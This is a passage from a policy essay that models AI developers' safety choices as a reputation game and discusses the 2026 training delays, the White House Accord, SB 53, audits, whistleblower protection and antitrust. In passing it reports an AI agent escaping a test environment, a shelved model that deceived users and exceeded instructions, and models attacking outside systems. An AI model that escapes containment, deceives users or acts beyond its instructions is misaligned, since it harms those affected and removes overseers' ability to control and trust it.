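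Karnofsky thinks some developers don't meet that second requirement. He argues that certain companies just behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If B will proceed whatever happens, a developer with a bonus of 1.5 should proceed as well. One company that is sure to proceed could therefore keep several more careful ones from slowing down.

Adding more developers makes cooperation harder, even if all of them mean well. Suppose A has four competitors, each with an 80% chance of holding back, and any one of them can take the lead by proceeding. If they decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is only 41%. A bonus of 1.5 makes A cautious when it faces one such competitor, but not when it faces four.

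Reputation can also stop a practice from spreading. Suppose a developer gets a bonus of 2.5 if it alone holds back, because it stands out, but 0.5 if its competitor does too. It then prefers to hold back when its competitor proceeds and to proceed when its competitor holds back. One developer ends up with the reputation for safety and the other with the faster product. That resembles how some people saw Anthropic and its competitors for years, though other explanations are just as plausible.

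### The delays of late 2026

Several developers slowed down in the second half of 2026, so we can compare the game with what they did. OpenAI was the first. On 18 August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

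No competitor copied this at once. Anthropic said that month that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause. On 19 August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) also describes a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before release, and a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry standards body. A developer that expected the government to delay its next model anyway would lose less by slowing down voluntarily.

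In September the companies began to talk about slowing down together. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. Former researchers' warnings had spread widely online, and employees were resigning. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power, and this shortage may have made a slower pace more attractive.

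*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. Developers in the middle range would be expected to behave this way, since each becomes more willing to slow down once it hears that the others are willing. But a developer gives up almost nothing by endorsing slower development, so one with a very low bonus would also have had good reason to endorse it and let its competitors slow down.

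OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, called this one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour.

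OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra apparently didn't depend on what competitors did, so it looks like the behaviour of a company with a bonus above 2. But OpenAI could have made the same decision without considering its reputation, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a poor product that businesses might have stopped using. OpenAI may also have been only meeting its own minimum, if its published policy required it to hold back a model with these faults. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed its flagship series by only weeks.

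Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, having postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

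News reports described Anthropic's announcement differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), from CNN, said that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Most others emphasised the delay to training, though *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also mentions paused launches. If Anthropic only held back finished models, its researchers could keep using them to build better ones, and the company might lose sales without losing its technical lead. Delaying pretraining postpones the next model for everyone, including Anthropic's staff.

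Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month gap. No law required the delay, and nine months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its implied pledge to pause. The company was therefore more cautious in November than its published promises required, which is some evidence against critics' expectation that it would use its new freedom only to go faster.

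Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the decision to delay, on their seventh day of trading. If they rose because investors approved of the delay, holding back was more profitable than the game assumes. But investors may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend, which some experts doubted, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. They may also have read the delay as a sign that the company felt safely ahead.

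Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other companies to delay as well. OpenAI responded the same day, but instead of matching the delay, Altman and company president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits but says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

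OpenAI says that limits have to be shared so that careful developers aren't left behind, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company in the middle range reasons this way. However, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without those details, a developer can't know whether the others are holding back, so a conditional promise gives it little reason to do so.

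In Anthropic's first reply, on 4 December, co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on OpenAI's proposed measure, which is how well a model predicts text, and offered to work together. He also argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Both companies had now shared information that would help them check on each other, but they hadn't agreed on what to measure.

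OpenAI and Anthropic are similar companies that faced the same pressures, and they might have slowed down at about the same time even if neither had known what the other was doing. Both had seen their models attack outside systems, both were losing safety researchers, and both were dealing with a government that had begun to take an interest in their most advanced models. These common causes are at least as strong as they were with the frameworks, so the timing doesn't establish that caution spread from OpenAI to Anthropic between August and November, or from Anthropic to OpenAI after Amodei's first essay on slowing down in September.

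The game can explain a pattern that these common causes don't. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a significantly better model for research on the next one, whatever its competitors do. It wants a law requiring everyone to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

A developer with the same reputational bonus throughout could hold all three positions, because it loses more from a longer delay. Suppose we multiply every payoff in the original table by *k*, which represents the length of the delay, and keep the bonus at 1.5. The developer then holds back alongside its competitor if the bonus is above *k*, and holds back alone if it is above 2*k*.

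| Length of delay *k* | Bonus needed to hold back together | Bonus needed to hold back alone | What a developer with a bonus of 1.5 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Holds back alone |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Holds back only if the other does |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Proceeds whatever the other does |

The reputational benefits can therefore outweigh the losses from a short delay by a single company, or from a longer one if competitors join in, but a very long delay needs some other motive or a law. Amodei gives different reasons for rejecting a halt, including the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He may hold them sincerely, but the pattern would look the same whether or not he does.

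Anthropic's decision in January will be a more informative test. If its safeguards aren't ready and no competitor has slowed down, a company that holds back only when others do will start training anyway. If Anthropic extends the delay instead, it will show that it cares more about its reputation, or about the dangers it fears from the next model, than about another few weeks of its lead.

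## How should rules be written if reputation drives some safety work?

No law required Anthropic to postpone its next model, and the company could reverse the decision. A legislature could require such caution, but developers get less credit for doing what everyone has to do. A rule therefore changes both what developers must do and what they gain by doing more.

### A pledge with dates but no penalties

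The newest American pledge relies almost entirely on reputation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign this one.

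Under the Accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor the models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
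4. an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the Accord creates no legal duties.

The Accord also had no dates at first. On 3 December, the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

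| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

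LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which is a better description, and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on board meetings is even weaker, because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

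Trump called the Accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president also favoured working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Londono, at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

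Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Duball quotes Pascal in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and notes that the signatories announced no way to enforce their promises.

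Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that "safety is how trust is earned". But safety earns trust only if outsiders can tell which companies are safe, and the Accord does little to help them. Anyone can check whether a company hired an auditor by December 31, but the auditor's findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish those findings, so it could meet every deadline without the public learning anything about its models.

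The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. Watchdogs noticed when xAI missed its deadline for a safety framework, and they could notice missed deadlines here too.

A second pledge in December gives outsiders even less to check. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The ten principles include building AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping it under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. It would be hard for a developer to prove that it had exceeded them, or for critics to prove a breach.

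### Raising the minimum

A legislature could instead set a stricter legal minimum. Economist Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) explains why a standard can improve even the products that already meet it, which gives some reason to hope that companies that now exceed the law would not simply settle at the new minimum.

In Ronnen's model, two companies choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. Quality is expensive to develop but adds nothing to the cost of each copy, which is also true of much AI model testing. A minimum standard forces the company with the lower-quality product to improve it, which makes the two products more alike and pushes prices down. The other company then improves its own product to restore some of the difference in quality.

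A simple version shows the size of the effect. The amount buyers would pay for one unit of quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and developing a product of quality *q* costs *q*²/200 per potential buyer.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Better company's quality | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Weaker company's quality | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Better company's price | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| Weaker company's price | 1.0 | 1.5 |
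| Share of potential buyers who buy | 79% | 81% |

The better company sells a slightly better product for less, and its profit falls by 22%. But a minimum of 10 would be too strict, because the weaker company would lose money and leave the market. With no competitor to differentiate itself from, the better company would lower its quality to 25.0, raise its price to 12.5 and sell to only half of the potential buyers.

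The better developer improves only because buyers pay for quality, and they are less likely to pay for protection against catastrophic risks. For those risks, the law would make the weaker developer safer but probably have little effect on the better one.

The worry that developers will settle at the legal minimum is more realistic if people reward them just for being above it. Suppose a developer pays 2*s*² for a safety level of *s* and earns a reward of 12 if it is at least one unit above the minimum, with nothing extra for going further. When the minimum is 2, reaching 3 costs an additional 10, so the developer does it. If the legislature raises the minimum to 2.6, earning the reward requires reaching 3.6, which costs 12.4 more than just complying. The developer therefore settles at 2.6, so the stricter law has lowered its safety level from 3.

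Four competitors that do only what the law requires would each rise from 2 to 2.6, so the average would improve. But that does little to make up for the leader's decline if the leader has the most powerful model. The legislature could avoid the decline by raising the minimum to 3, the level the leader had already reached, so a small increase can be worse than a large one.

Regulators could also publish safety grades, so that developers got credit for every step above the minimum. But developers would then concentrate on whatever raised their grades.

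### Holding developers to their own promises

California's SB 53 takes a different approach and makes a large developer follow its own framework. This gives outsiders a reason to believe the framework, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A promise is worth publishing only if

*R* > *C* + *pL*,

where *R* is what it earns in reputation, *C* is the cost of keeping it, *p* is the chance that a breach comes to light, and *L* is what the developer would then lose.

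Suppose a promise to have outsiders test every model would earn a developer $8 million in reputation and cost $5 million to keep. A sincere developer does the work but has a 10% chance of accidentally falling short, which it would admit. An insincere developer skips the work and has a 50% chance of being found out. The table shows what each would gain by publishing the promise, in millions of dollars.

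| Loss after a breach | Sincere developer | Insincere developer | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 | Both |
| 20 | 1 | −2 | Only the sincere one |
| 40 | −1 | −12 | Neither |

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is in the first row, where it deters nobody. The total loss could be much larger, because a developer with a proven violation might also lose customers or face lawsuits. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action under a California computer fraud law over its models' attack on Hugging Face. In this example, a total loss between $16 million and $30 million stops the empty promise but not the sincere one, and a loss above $30 million stops both.

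Better detection deters insincere developers more selectively than a bigger fine does. If audits had a 90% chance of exposing the insincere developer, a loss of about $9 million would deter it, and the sincere developer would have little to fear from a loss of that size.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one framework to comply with the law and another as voluntary policy, which may be a sign that enforcement discourages promises. OpenAI's promise to halt development and the safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute appear only in its voluntary document. A company would want to keep such promises out of court because they are expensive to keep and easy to break.

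But the companies had other reasons to write two documents. Legislators define severe risks differently from developers, and on several subjects the legal documents are stricter. Anthropic also published its compliance framework before SB 53 took effect, and so before any enforcement. The paired documents are therefore weak evidence of deterrence. The evidence would be stronger if a court punished one developer for breaking a promise and the others then removed similar promises from their legal documents.

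One remedy is to punish concealment more severely than failure. A regulator could charge $40 million for a breach the developer hid and $5 million for one it promptly reported. The sincere developer would then expect to gain $2.5 million from its promise, so it would publish. The insincere developer would still lose $12 million on average if it hid its breach. But it could skip the work, report the breach, pay $5 million and keep the remaining $3 million of its $8 million, unless the report ruined its reputation. The lower penalty should therefore apply only to a developer that had made a serious attempt to keep its word.

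Another remedy is to set a minimum for what developers must promise. New York's pending bill would let a state office set such standards for frameworks. The office would have to know enough to set them well, whereas SB 53 relies on developers' knowledge of their own models.

### Making hidden work visible

In the earlier example, a developer gets credit only for the safety work outsiders can see. When the visible share rose from one third to all of it, the developer's preferred level of safety rose from 1 to 3. A law that makes safety work visible can therefore have the same effect as a stricter minimum, without requiring officials to decide how much safety is enough.

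Audits are especially useful for work that a company can't safely describe in public, such as guarding its model weights. An auditor could inspect the servers and publish only a verdict, so the developer would get credit for the security and a thief would learn very little.

Legislators have struggled to make audits compulsory. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, while Illinois kept one.

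An audit requirement achieves little if the auditor checks the wrong thing. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google proposal under which established audit firms would visit a developer once a year and initially check whether it had followed its own stated process. Such an audit would expose broken promises, but a developer with a weak process could pass easily while one with an ambitious process might fail. The audit would therefore add to the pressure on developers to promise less. In the chemical industry, certification of this kind made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents.

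An auditor that depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random, which would make leniency less profitable because no developer could reward it with repeat business. But few people can evaluate a frontier model, and a random draw might send a team with little experience of biology to judge a biological risk. Every assessor in the pool would therefore have to be qualified for any assessment they might be assigned.

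Standard disclosures are cheaper than audits. If every developer had to state how many hours its outside testers worked, what access they had and whether they began before staff were using the model, customers could compare the answers. Developers would try to look good on the published measures, perhaps by paying for many hours of shallow testing. Regulators could reduce this by changing some of the measures from year to year, but that would make comparisons over time harder.

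Staff can reveal things that an auditor or a form would miss. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the rules it compared, but not in the RAISE Act or the Seoul commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic both want such protections to be mandatory across the industry.

A small change in employees' willingness to speak can have a large effect on whether a violation is reported. Suppose 50 employees know that their company has broken its framework, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, that falls to 22%.

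An employee who reports a concern, however, may misjudge the risk or reveal something dangerous. A law can limit this harm by protecting reports to a designated official who can read confidential documents, without necessarily protecting leaks to the press. The official must be able to act on the reports, or they won't change anything.

### Turning established practice into law

Voluntary safety work can be a trial run for legislation. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, February 2025) argues that safety rules often develop this way. Airlines, for instance, adopted standards through their trade associations before American regulators made them compulsory. Legislators can learn from a trial whether a practice works and what it costs, which is hard to predict for a new technology.

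The timing of a legal requirement affects whether any developer will adopt a safeguard voluntarily. Suppose a safeguard costs 12 to develop and earns the developer 5 a year in reputation for as long as its competitors lack it. If the law will require the safeguard of everyone after two years, the developer can expect to earn only 10, which doesn't cover the cost. If the requirement begins after three years, it can expect to earn 15, which does. Legislators could announce the length of this period in advance, much as a patent gives an inventor a fixed time to profit from an idea.

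A developer that wants to burden its competitors would prefer a shorter waiting period, and so might the public, since three years is a long time in AI. Anthropic's implied pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years, so a legislature that waited three years to copy it would have acted after the pledge had ended.

The law could instead make a practice compulsory once half of the large developers had adopted it. The period would then fit the pace of the industry, but companies that disliked the practice could delay the requirement by keeping adoption just below half.

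Courts can also turn common practice into a legal duty without new legislation. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant didn't take reasonable care, and courts often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on a paper by the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, explains that a safety measure can become part of this standard once it is common and experts approve of it, even if some companies still don't use it. A developer without such a measure would then have a weak defense if sued after an accident, even if it had never signed a pledge.

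This would encourage slower companies to catch up with the middle of the industry but give the leaders no reason to pull further ahead. Companies might even hold back together, since it's hard to argue that normal care includes a measure nobody uses. However, courts don't have to accept common practice as a defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugboat companies supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

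Negligence law also depends on someone suffering harm, proving what caused it and finding a defendant who can pay. It therefore works far better for a leaked database than for a disaster that might kill thousands and bankrupt the developer. Wildeford similarly notes that a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania led to the state's first dam safety law, but that some AI disasters might be too large to leave a second chance.

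### Letting competitors coordinate

A developer that will slow down only if others do needs to know what the others are doing, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. American antitrust law makes asking risky. A company may slow down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow, but competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they supply.

On 18 September 2026, six days after the biggest developers endorsed slower development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that company leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just reach the same opinion. Amodei had asked the government for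 a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Amodei's legal concern is reasonable, because courts don't readily accept safety as a justification for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition and an industry couldn't overrule that choice.

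The engineers' case also illustrates the main objection to an exemption, which is that a profitable restriction can look like a precaution. If four developers postponed their next models by three months, they might use the time to improve safeguards, but they could also keep charging for their existing models without competition from better ones. Customers couldn't easily tell which of these was the reason for the delay.

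In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct than an exemption. But companies mainly learn from it when the government won't act against them, and private customers filed the September lawsuit, which guidance would not have prevented. Only Congress could give the companies firm protection from such suits.

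The case for an antitrust exemption is much stronger for some subjects than for others. Customers lose almost nothing when developers share information about dangerous incidents or testing methods. Agreements on release dates could harm customers a lot, and agreements on prices have nothing to do with safety. Congress could exempt only information sharing about incidents and testing, require a government observer at the meetings, and let the exemption expire after a few years.

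That would not help developers agree on a delay, which those in the middle range of the earlier game need to do. A law imposing the same waiting period on everyone would work better, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another. It would also bind a developer that had no intention of slowing down. The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards, but the Accord doesn't bind unwilling developers, and an invitation from the White House doesn't change antitrust law.

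### Whose practices become the rule?

Rules that build on voluntary work start from what the largest companies already do. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

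Critics can reasonably object that incumbents are writing their own rules. A company that gets its existing practices into law pays almost nothing to comply and can say that it supports regulation, while its smaller competitors may have to develop those practices from scratch. A $2 million annual audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million a year, but only 0.004% for one earning $50 billion.

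Pielemeier and colleagues compared what five large developers have asked for. Microsoft's position dates from 2023 and the others are more recent.

| Developer | Outside checks | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Assessors chosen at random | A new agency could block a dangerous model |
| OpenAI | Independent audits in every state law | Doesn't say whether the government's testing centre should have it |
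| Google | Annual audits, at first of a developer's own process | Developers would certify themselves to an industry-funded body |
| Microsoft | Testing as part of a licence | A regulator would license models |
| Meta | Doesn't mention audits | Rejects review before release |

Some of these positions suit the companies that hold them. Meta, which has the least demanding proposal, warns that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Anthropic was already admitting outside evaluators when it signed the Accord, so the promise to hire an auditor by 31 December required less change from it than from a company with no outside evaluators.

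The same overlap could have an innocent explanation. Companies may adopt the practices they think work and then recommend them for the same reason.

Legislators can learn more by asking whether a company's proposal would require it to do something it doesn't already do. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture itself, so random assignment would take away some of its control. Its proposal for an agency that could block models would also constrain it, but the draft bill that leaked in October would have required the government to go to court first. Legislators should judge a company's support by the text it offers them, since a general statement of principle leaves room for a much weaker bill.
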